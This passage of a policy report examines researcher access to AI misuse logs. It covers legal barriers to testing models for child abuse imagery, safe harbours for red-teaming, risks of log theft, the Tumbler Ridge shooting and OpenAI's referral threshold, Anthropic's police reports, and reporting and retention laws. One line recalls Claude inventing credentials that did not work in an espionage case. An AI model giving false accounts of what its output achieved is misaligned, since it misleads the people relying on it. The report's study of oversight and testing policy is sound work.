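The evidence for rotating staff and limiting their hours is mostly indirect. If Feinstein's result applies to researchers, a few longer sessions might be better than brief daily exposure to abusive material, but his study did not test schedules. *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators* followed moderators in a resilience programme for 18 months. Studies like this have to account for people who quit, since those who remain may have been healthier from the start.

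Strict confidentiality could harm researchers. In the international sample, moderators who had told fewer people about their work had worse symptoms, though distress may instead have led them to avoid the subject. Even so, a secure research environment that forbids researchers to discuss what they read should at least provide them with a therapist who is permitted to hear it.

### When possession is a crime

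Logs can contain pictures as well as text, because people upload photographs for a model to alter. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (Mai, Heine and colleagues, 2026) compares the law in England and Wales with American law and finds no working legal route for researchers to test whether AI systems can produce child abuse imagery.

| Material or activity | England and Wales | American federal law |
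|---|---|---|
| Possessing a realistic AI-generated abuse image | A crime | A crime if it shows an identifiable child, looks like a real child or is obscene |
| Possessing written advice on abusing children | A crime, with a defence for legitimate reasons | No specific offence |
| Testing whether a model can produce abuse images | Ministers can create a defence, but it is not yet operating | No exemption |

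A chatbot's reply could be illegal to possess in England even if the log contained no pictures. A researcher could claim a legitimate reason for having it, but she might have to persuade a court. In 2000 the High Court considered the case of a Bristol lecturer who said he had collected indecent photographs of children for research. It accepted that research could be a legitimate reason for possession, but told courts to be sceptical of such claims.

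The law on making an image, which includes downloading one, is stricter. The *Exception for criminal proceedings, investigations etc* applies if making the image was necessary to prevent, detect or investigate crime. An academic studying how offenders phrase their requests could not safely rely on this exception.

Researchers can sometimes avoid looking at abuse images. In 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory searched for abuse material in LAION-5B, a public list of billions of web images used to train AI models. He compared hashes instead of viewing the pictures, and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, which may lawfully examine such material, checked many of the matches. Hash matching finds only known abuse images.

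Researchers also test their methods on lawful substitutes, such as adult nudity or ordinary pictures of children. Mai and colleagues warn that the results may not hold for real abuse material, because a model may represent it differently. Without lawful access to that material, researchers can't find out how misleading the substitutes are.

#### Britain's authorised testers

In November 2025 David Hanson, a Home Office minister, wrote in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* that companies were legally blocked from testing whether an AI model could produce abuse material, or took a significant legal risk if they did. Developers therefore could not tell when their safeguards failed. Hanson explained the British government's plan to let approved organisations test models. These could include AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation,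 according to the government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*.

Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* came into force on 29 June 2026, but it only lets ministers create the defence through regulations. They can attach conditions, charge fees and withdraw a tester's authorisation. The defence can also cover written advice on abusing children, so testers could check a chatbot's written replies as well as its pictures.

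Even then, the defence would cover only activities connected with testing technology, so a university that wanted to study offenders' past conversations might not qualify unless it also used those conversations to test a model.

The United States has no equivalent. Tech Policy Press' *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* reports that Riana Pfefferkorn has urged Congress to protect companies that test their models for this purpose. She renewed the call in January 2026, after xAI's chatbot Grok produced sexualised images of people without their consent. For now, companies test with lawful content where they can. They must report any illegal material a test produces to NCMEC or another authority, according to the Tech Coalition's *How red teaming can help reduce child safety risks in generative AI* (2026).

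### Safe harbours for outside testers

Researchers who study less dangerous misuse also take risks, because companies' terms of service often forbid the requests they need to make. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reported that companies had suspended researchers' accounts without warning or a chance to appeal. Some researchers had delayed safety work or chosen less sensitive subjects as a result.

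The proposal asked developers for two commitments. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow its rules for disclosing flaws. Under a technical safe harbour, it would also promise not to suspend their accounts. To stop criminals from posing as researchers, a company could let universities or nonprofits vouch for them, or offer a proper appeal after a suspension.

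Companies have adopted parts of this proposal. OpenAI extended its existing protection to academic research on model safety after seeing a draft. IBM (2025) promises to support good-faith testing but defines it as the search for security flaws, so a test of whether a chatbot will write propaganda might not qualify. In January 2026 HackerOne (2026), which runs programmes that reward people for reporting software flaws, published a standard safe harbour for AI research. It helps a researcher only if the company she is studying adopts it.

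Since 2022, the US Justice Department's policy has been not to prosecute good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law. But research unrelated to security may still create liability under hacking and copyright law, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*. CyberScoop describes HackerOne's framework as an attempt to give AI research, including work on safety, protection similar to the Justice Department's.

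A prosecutors' policy does not protect researchers from private lawsuits. In 2023 X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that had criticised hate speech on the platform. X alleged that the centre had broken the platform's terms by collecting posts automatically, and had broken hacking law by using another organisation's login to a commercial search tool. A federal judge dismissed the case in March 2024, concluding that X wanted to punish the centre for its speech. X appealed.

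Safe harbours for testing would do little to protect a researcher who reads logs with the developer's permission, since she isn't breaking into anything. She would instead need the developer to promise not to sue over her findings and to cover her costs if a user sued her.

### The Stanford Internet Observatory

Politicians can also put pressure on researchers. In 2020 the Stanford Internet Observatory helped run the Election Integrity Partnership, in which academics and students tracked false claims about voting and reported some of them to social media companies. In 2023 a House subcommittee led by Jim Jordan, a Republican, subpoenaed Stanford's records. Conservative activists sued the university and some of the researchers.

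Jordan's subcommittee argued that the project had helped the government censor Americans. It pointed to the researchers' contacts with a federal cybersecurity agency and to their reporting of posts by conservatives. The researchers replied that they had used their own right to free speech and that the companies had made their own decisions. By the researchers' count, the companies removed, labelled or restricted about a third of the links the project sent them.

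Researchers and students received abuse and threats. By June 2024 Stanford had spent millions of dollars on legal costs, and several observatory staff had left or not had their contracts renewed. Jordan celebrated this as a victory for free speech. Stanford denied that it was dismantling the observatory because of outside pressure, said its work on child safety would continue, and criticised the investigations for discouraging research.

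Congress could legitimately ask whether officials had used universities to suppress speech that they could not lawfully suppress themselves, but that did not justify threats against students. That month the Supreme Court rejected a related lawsuit against the government because the plaintiffs had not shown that officials caused their injuries, without deciding whether the officials had violated free speech.

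The subcommittee also obtained the project's internal case files, which mainly concerned public posts, and published many of them. If a university held copies of private chats, a similar subpoena could expose users who had nothing to do with the dispute. Researchers could reduce that risk by leaving the chats on the developer's system and keeping only their notes.

### What a thief could learn

A stolen misuse log can save an offender a lot of work. Suppose 10,000 people try to get dangerous help from a model and 40 succeed. Each person knows only what they tried, but someone who steals the log can go straight to the 40 successful conversations. The thief might also learn from reviewers' notes which of those worried the company most, and can see from the failed attempts what not to try.

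Logs about biological weapons stay dangerous longer than logs about most cyberattacks. Once a software company fixes a flaw, instructions for exploiting it work only against people who have not updated. Human biology cannot be updated this way, so a conversation containing useful information about a pathogen could remain dangerous for decades. Waiting two years before sharing logs might therefore make some hacking conversations safe to study, but would reduce the risk from conversations about biological weapons much less.

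Mai and colleagues describe a problem with publishing research on abuse imagery. Security researchers usually tell a company about a flaw and delay publication until the company has a fix. But the operator of an app that makes fake nude pictures profits from the abuse and may use a warning to avoid detection. Documenting methods that offenders already use widely adds little risk, but publishing a newly invented one may add a lot.

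Hackers have targeted defenders' collections before. In December 2020 the security company FireEye announced that state-sponsored hackers had stolen the tools it used to test its customers' defences. It published more than 300 countermeasures to help others detect the tools. The following month Google reported that North Korean hackers had posed as security researchers to infect real researchers' computers. People who study misuse logs would be obvious targets for the same trick.

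Sharing copies increases the risk of theft. If ten universities each had a 2% chance of having their copy stolen in a given year, and the thefts were independent, the chance of at least one theft would be 18%. Using a single secure environment would make most of those copies unnecessary, but it would need better protection because it would be a more valuable target.

### Restricting, removing and insuring

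Developers could restrict some material more than others, letting many approved researchers read conversations about fraud but only a few specialists read those about pathogens. This is sensible, but someone must classify each conversation before researchers see it. If the developer does this alone, it could put records that embarrass it in the most restricted category, so outsiders should be able to challenge its choices.

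A developer could also remove the model's replies and keep the user's requests. The replies usually contain the most dangerous instructions, and a label could still record whether the model refused. But researchers could no longer tell whether the model's help was any good. In Anthropic's 2025 espionage case, for example, they would not learn that Claude had invented credentials that did not work. Anything dangerous that users pasted into their requests would also remain.

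Training and insurance help with some of the personal risks. A researcher can learn how to store files safely, when to stop reading and whom to call if she opens an illegal picture. Gauthier and colleagues found that negative thoughts strongly predicted symptoms, and they also recommend teaching people to challenge such thoughts. But negative thoughts are part of depression itself, so this correlation does not show that the teaching would prevent it. Insurance could pay for therapy or a lawyer in a civil case, but it would not make illegal possession lawful.

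Supporters of outside access can also point out that developers' own reviewers take many of these risks, often with less freedom to publish what they find. Some have little job security or support. Of the international moderators, 79% earned the equivalent of $30,000 a year or less, and *When Testing AI Tests Us* notes that many red-teamers lack the health benefits of full-time employees.

Reading abusive conversations can harm researchers, and each additional reader is another person at risk. But a company that pays contractors to read these conversations cannot consistently refuse to share them with a university because they are too distressing, provided the university supports its researchers at least as well. The company has a stronger case for refusing when a conversation contains instructions for a biological weapon, because a leak could hurt people who never agreed to take the risk.

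## Should the law make companies keep logs or report users?

AI developers largely decide for themselves how long to keep misuse logs and when to report a user to the police. OpenAI had already banned the ChatGPT account of a teenager who killed eight people in Canada in February 2026, and the victims' families argued that the company had handled these decisions badly. Keeping records longer or legally requiring companies to report users might not have stopped her. American constitutional law also limits how far a government can make companies monitor their users.

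### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, who later carried out the shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. According to *OpenAI Tried to Hide ChatGPT Giving Extremely Specific Advice* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), the chats contained graphic descriptions of mass violence, and employees discussed whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not report it. Its system for recognising banned users then missed a second account that Van Rootselaar opened.

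On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar, 18, shot her mother and stepbrother dead at home. At her former school she killed an educational assistant and five students aged 12 and 13, injured 27 other people and then killed herself. OpenAI found the second account only after her name became public, and gave it to the police.

In a letter to Canada's AI minister on 26 February, OpenAI's vice president of global policy explained why the company had not reported the account in June (O'Leary 2026). Reviewers had not found "credible and imminent planning", the company's threshold for a referral. She wrote that OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible, so that reviewers could refer someone who had not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack, and that it would have reported the account under the new criteria. OpenAI also promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection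 of banned users who return, and regular checks of the thresholds its automated systems use.

By September OpenAI faced 37 claims, including 30 from new plaintiffs, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed the company for the new lawsuits, saying it had walked away from mediation (The Canadian Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026).

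The province sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco on 21 September. It wants damages and a court order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026). The province alleges that safety staff recommended calling the police and that Altman and other leaders overruled them. O'Leary did not mention any such disagreement in the letter.

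### What longer records or sharing could have changed

Longer retention would have made no difference in June 2025, because OpenAI's staff had already read the conversations. It could have mattered later. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had been changing its referral criteria for several months, so the changes probably began before the attack. If the company had applied the new criteria to people it had banned under the old ones, it might have reported Van Rootselaar in time. A strict 30-day limit would have erased the June conversations before such a review. OpenAI probably still had them, because the preservation order in the *New York Times* case covered most consumer chats that month.

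To catch the second account, OpenAI needed to recognise that it belonged to the same person, which depends more on keeping phone numbers, payment details or device identifiers than on keeping conversations. Someone who opens a free account with a new email address may leave few of these details to match.

Sharing between companies would have helped only if Van Rootselaar had also used another company's service. Even then, the existing exchanges would probably not have carried the warning, because Lantern covers child sexual exploitation and the Frontier Model Forum's agreement covers attacks on models and large-scale dangers. A company that received the warning would also have had to make the same difficult judgement with access to less of the conversation.

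Nobody can know what the police would have done with a referral. It would have given them more than seven months to act, but a violent conversation is not always grounds for an arrest or a search. Researchers might have helped OpenAI choose a better threshold by comparing flagged conversations with what the users later did. A developer's log rarely contains that information, so they would also have needed police or court records.

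The records are still valuable after the attack. On 14 October US authorities charged a man in Washington State with conspiring with Van Rootselaar to plan the attack. *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* (Weichel, 2026) reports that British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, has complained that the province could not get the chats. OpenAI may have had a legal reason to refuse, since American law restricts voluntary disclosure of messages, but the lawsuit gives the province another way to ask for the chats.

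### The man who said he was joking

In August 2026 a man told Claude that he had bought an AR-15 rifle and had Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, "in his sights". Anthropic reported him to the San Francisco police. He told *The San Francisco Standard* that he had been joking, and the police did not detain or charge him, according to an Al Jazeera article in Grenada Chronicle's *The chatbot murder guide* (2026).

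Boguslaw reports in *The American Prospect* that Anthropic refused to show the police the messages, citing its internal policy. The refusal kept the conversation private, but it left the police with a name and an accusation and no way to judge whether the man had been joking.

The San Francisco Focal's *Anthropic Reported Users to SFPD for Threats Made in Claude Chats* (2026) summarises police records that the *Standard* obtained. Anthropic had made at least nine reports that year about threats to its staff and offices, five of them based on conversations with Claude or customer support. In all five it gave the police identifying details, such as names, email addresses or billing addresses, even when its own security staff doubted the threat.

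One of the five was an Oklahoma man who was angry about a refund and wrote that he would come to the office with his pistol. An Anthropic employee found that he had a violent criminal history and considered the threat credible, although the company has no office in Oklahoma. The man later said that Anthropic "did what it was supposed to do", and he still uses Claude.

OpenAI failed to report Van Rootselaar, who went on to kill, and Anthropic reported a man who apparently meant no harm. Both companies had to infer intent from text. Fazl Barez, an AI safety researcher at Oxford, told Al Jazeera that current models cannot do this reliably. A lower threshold for reporting would catch more people like Van Rootselaar, but attackers are so rare that most of the extra reports would be about people who were never going to hurt anyone.

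Anthropic also had a personal interest in the San Francisco cases because the threats were against its own staff, but it has reported threats against others too. *‘You are never truly anonymous’* (Constantin, 2026) says that Florida deputies arrested a woman at home in October after the company reported a chat in which she allegedly threatened to "shoot up" a sheriff's office. She faces a second-degree felony charge, according to *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026).

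Users can appeal to the company to reverse a ban, but not to undo a police visit. Anthropic received about 52,000 appeals in the second half of 2025 and overturned about 1,700 bans, or 3%.

### Two American models for a legal duty

The United States already makes private companies help the police in two ways that lawmakers could copy. Companies must report child abuse material they find, though they do not have to search for it. Under the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, banks must keep records of customers and their transactions, and report some of those transactions to the government.

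| | Child-abuse reporting | Bank Secrecy Act |
|---|---|---|
| Must the company look? | No | Yes, under rules added since 1970 |
| What must it keep? | The contents of a report, for a year | Identity and transaction records, generally for five years |
| What must it report? | Apparent abuse it becomes aware of | Cash transactions above $10,000, and suspicious activity |
| Possible AI version | Report a credible threat if a reviewer finds one | Verify users' identities and keep records of specified dangerous requests |

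An AI law based on child-abuse reporting would have applied to Van Rootselaar's first account only if its reporting threshold had been lower than OpenAI's. A law based on the banking rules might have made her second account harder to open, because OpenAI would have had to check who she was. But it would also have ended anonymous use for everyone who asks a chatbot about an illness, a debt or a violent partner.

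The banking model also produces records for investigators. The law bars banks from telling customers that they have filed a suspicious activity report, and outsiders can't normally read one. Copying the Bank Secrecy Act would therefore create more records without giving academics any right to study them.

### What the Fourth Amendment allows

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people from unreasonable searches by the government. In *Katz v. United States* (1967), the Supreme Court established that surveillance is a search if it violates a reasonable expectation of privacy. A company that reads its users' chats for its own reasons is not the government, so the amendment does not apply. Lawyers call this the private search doctrine.

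The Fourth Amendment can apply to a company's search if the government encourages or takes part in it so much that the company is acting on the government's behalf. People convicted with the help of child-abuse reports have argued that the law requiring those reports amounts to such encouragement. Federal appeals courts have rejected the argument because companies remain free not to search. In *United States v. Rosenow*, one of these courts wrote that "mandated reporting is different than mandated searching", as de Mello Barreto explains.

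The doctrine lets the police repeat a company's search but not go beyond it. In 2021 the same court ruled in *United States v. Wilson* that an investigator needed a warrant to open images that Google's software had matched by hash but no employee had viewed for that report. Two other appeals courts had been more permissive about hash matches. If a court applied *Wilson* to chatbots, the police might need a warrant to read a conversation that only a classifier had flagged, because a classifier's score is much weaker evidence than a matching hash.

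#### Why chats may differ from bank records

A duty to keep records raises a separate issue. In *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), the Supreme Court upheld the Bank Secrecy Act. De Mello Barreto identifies three reasons that matter for AI:

- The government could not see the stored records without a legal process such as a subpoena.
- The rules covered particular kinds of transaction and did not amount to general surveillance.
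- The records had a clear connection to law enforcement.

Two years later, in *United States v. Miller*, the Court ruled that customers had no reasonable expectation of privacy in records held by their bank. This became the third-party doctrine, under which people generally lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they voluntarily give to someone else. If the doctrine applied fully to chatbots, the Fourth Amendment would not require police to get a warrant for chats, although the Stored Communications Act still might.

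Courts have since limited the doctrine. In 2010, a federal appeals court held in *United States v. Warshak* that people keep a reasonable expectation of privacy in emails held by their provider. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant for records of where a person's phone has been, even though a phone company holds them. The Court considered how revealing the data were, how much they covered, and whether the company collected them automatically and in a way people couldn't avoid.

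Chats are at least as revealing as location records. A phone's location may suggest that its owner visited a clinic, while a chat may contain the symptoms, the diagnosis and what the person is afraid to tell a partner. Chats can also cover years of someone's life. De Mello Barreto finds the third factor the weakest, because people choose to type a question, whereas a phone reveals its location automatically. But a law forcing companies to keep chats would weaken that objection, since users could no longer delete them.

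*Carpenter* mainly limits how the police obtain records, so it does not forbid every storage rule. A law that required developers to keep a narrow set of dangerous requests, and the police to get a warrant to read them, would have a good chance of surviving a court challenge. A law that required developers to store everyone's conversations would be much less likely to survive, and one that required them to search all those conversations for the police would be the hardest to defend. De Mello Barreto suggests further safeguards, including deletion deadlines, a ban on using the data for lesser crimes, and a right for users to sue if someone accesses their data improperly.

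### Would companies stop looking?

If the law requires a company to report only the misuse it finds, the company can avoid reporting by not looking. In 2023, for example, Apple made 267 child-abuse reports to the CyberTipline, while Meta's Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp together made more than 30 million. The gap reflects how much each company chooses to scan, as well as differences between their products.

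AI developers have several ways to avoid seeing misuse. De Mello Barreto mentions models that run on the user's device, and homomorphic encryption, which would let a company's servers process a prompt without being able to read it. A developer could also employ fewer reviewers. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that could not keep up with the disturbing messages. A reporting duty without more staff might therefore achieve little.

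Lawsuits, like a reporting duty, can discourage developers from reviewing chats. Suppose one developer's reviewers find 1,000 worrying users in a year and report 990 of them, and one of the other ten commits a murder. The developer's log will show that it knew about that user. A competitor that reviewed nothing would have no such record, although a court might still find it negligent. The Tumbler Ridge families have a stronger case against OpenAI because its staff read the chats.

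The objection is serious but not decisive, because developers also look for misuse to protect themselves, satisfy customers and stop rivals from copying their models, and would still have those reasons under a reporting law. Meta's millions of reports show that a company may search extensively even when it is legally free to stop.

The banking model fits chatbots worst when it comes to requiring companies to search for misuse. Banks must monitor transactions, and the courts allow this partly because bank records have little Fourth Amendment protection. If chats have more, requiring AI companies to search them could turn the companies into agents of the police and make the evidence they find unusable in court. A safer law would make developers disclose whether they monitor chats, what they look for and how many reviewers they employ. It wouldn't force a careless company to monitor chats, but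 the public would know that the company doesn't.

### Would users still confide in a chatbot?

People may also stop telling chatbots about violent thoughts if they expect the company to call the police. This could lead to deaths, because a chatbot might have calmed some of them down or directed them to a counsellor.

The closest evidence concerns therapists. In 1976 California's highest court held in *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* that therapists had a duty to protect people whom their patients threatened, and many states adopted similar rules. The economist Griffin Edwards compared states over time in *Doing Their Duty* (2014) and estimated that mandatory duties to warn increased homicides by 5%. This may be because patients kept their plans to themselves or therapists avoided dangerous patients.

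One study of state laws can't settle the matter, especially since a chatbot is not a therapist. Many people use it for recipes or spreadsheets and would barely notice a reporting rule. A few may confide in it because they think no human is listening, and a broad rule would be most likely to silence those people. The Oklahoma man's continued use of Claude shows that a police report does not always destroy trust, but he was not someone who confided in it because he thought no human was listening.

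Companies can also lose trust by staying silent. After Tumbler Ridge, parents could reasonably ask why a company had read such conversations and told nobody. Jenin Younes, an American civil liberties lawyer, told Al Jazeera that forcing companies to build a surveillance system was "probably a bridge too far", but that the danger of mass killings was hard to dismiss. A reporting rule would probably damage trust less if it covered only credible threats to life rather than every suspected crime, a trained person checked each threat, and the company explained the rule to users in advance.

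### From research to policing

A log that a company keeps to study misuse can become a tool for watching people, a form of function creep. Studying misuse and dealing with the police already overlap. In one of the San Francisco cases, the Anthropic employee who spoke to the police was a threat intelligence analyst, and he did not consider the threat credible.

Boguslaw describes a wider security operation at Anthropic, which told *The Wall Street Journal* in July that it tracked worrying behaviour over time through a "person-of-interest process". A job advertisement for an intelligence specialist listed activism alongside terrorism and crime among the threats to investigate. A company that holds people's private conversations and also monitors protests against it needs a strict barrier between the two activities, though Boguslaw does not show that Anthropic searches chats for its critics.

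Governments can expand the use of records too. Congress passed the Bank Secrecy Act to fight tax evasion and organised crime, and after the attacks of September 2001 it added counterterrorism intelligence to the Act's purposes. Logs kept to catch bioterrorists could similarly be used to investigate drug users, migrants or women seeking abortions.

Copies of misuse logs shared for research need their own legal protection. American health researchers can use certificates of confidentiality, which generally stop courts from forcing them to hand over data that identify participants. A similar rule for research copies would barely hinder the police, because they could still seek a warrant for the developer's original. A researcher who came across an apparent plan for an attack would need a way to alert the developer, which could identify the user and check whether its staff had already acted.

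### What current laws require

The main incident-reporting laws for advanced AI concern harm caused by models more than suspicious users. None of them gives researchers access to chats.

| Law | What must a developer report? | Must it keep misuse logs? | Can researchers see chats? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents, within 15 days | No | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027 | Safety incidents, within 72 hours | No | No |
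| EU AI Act | Serious incidents involving the most capable models | Only records of incidents | No |
| EU Digital Services Act | Suspected crimes threatening life, if the service counts as hosting | No | Possibly, for designated services |
| Canada's Bill C-34, not yet law | Its criteria for telling the police, and how often it does so | No | No |

#### California and New York

California's law mostly covers catastrophes, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon, and some failures to control a model. Its definition of catastrophic risk requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Van Rootselaar killed eight people and injured 27, so the attack would have fallen below the threshold even if it had been the kind of incident the law covers. Developers must alert an authority within 24 hours if a critical safety incident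 poses an imminent risk of death, but a user's violent conversation is not by itself such an incident. New York's law is similar in scope.

#### The EU

The EU's definition of a serious incident is broader because it includes a single death that an AI system directly or indirectly led to, so an attack like the one at Tumbler Ridge might qualify if the chatbot had contributed to it. Developers that sign the code of practice accompanying the AI Act should report a death within 10 days and keep their records of an incident for at least five years. The five-year rule would preserve evidence about a known disaster, but not the thousands of flagged conversations with no known victim.

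The AI Act will also require providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to keep automatically generated logs for at least six months. These logs are meant to help trace how the system behaved. An ordinary chatbot is not high-risk by default.

The Digital Services Act comes closest to a duty to report users. Article 18 requires hosting services, which store content for users, to inform the authorities promptly if they learn of a suspected crime that threatens someone's life or safety. The Act also forbids a general obligation to monitor users, so it resembles the American rule on child abuse. It is unclear whether a chatbot counts as a hosting service, particularly because the Commission has designated ChatGPT as a search engine.

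#### Canada's Bill C-34

The Canadian government introduced *Bill C-34* (House of Commons of Canada, 2026) on 10 June 2026, four months after the shooting. If a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, the chatbot would have to interrupt the conversation and direct the user to a crisis service staffed by people. The company would not have to call the police, but it would have to tell a new Digital Safety Commission its criteria, "if any", for doing so, the number of referrals and the circumstances of each.

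That would have let the commission question OpenAI's threshold before an attack, but a company with no criteria could apparently comply by disclosing that it had none. Epoch Times' *Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* makes the opposite objection, that the disclosure rule will encourage companies to give the police sensitive chats that officers would otherwise need a court's permission to read. This could happen, since a company with few referrals may fear looking negligent. The commission could reduce that pressure by also asking how many referrals proved unfounded.

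The bill's only preservation rule for violent content applies to social media. A platform that removes content inciting violence or terrorism must keep it for one year and then destroy what it would not ordinarily retain. The rule does not cover chatbots, so it would not have required OpenAI to keep Van Rootselaar's conversations.

The bill would also let the commission accredit research organisations and order companies to give them data. Researchers could choose only from an inventory that each company submits, and the bill excludes the content of chats from that inventory. They might learn how many harmful replies users flagged and how the company handled them, but they could not read a conversation or examine the circumstances of a police referral.

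Much about the bill could still change. Members of Parliament began the second reading debate on 21 October, and Geist (2026), in *Regulator First, Rules Later*, counts roughly 50 key decisions that the bill leaves to the cabinet and the future commission. American officials are still relying on persuasion. In early December, a coalition of state and local prosecutors urged AI companies to do more to stop people from using chatbots to plan gun violence, according to ABC News' *Prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* (2026).
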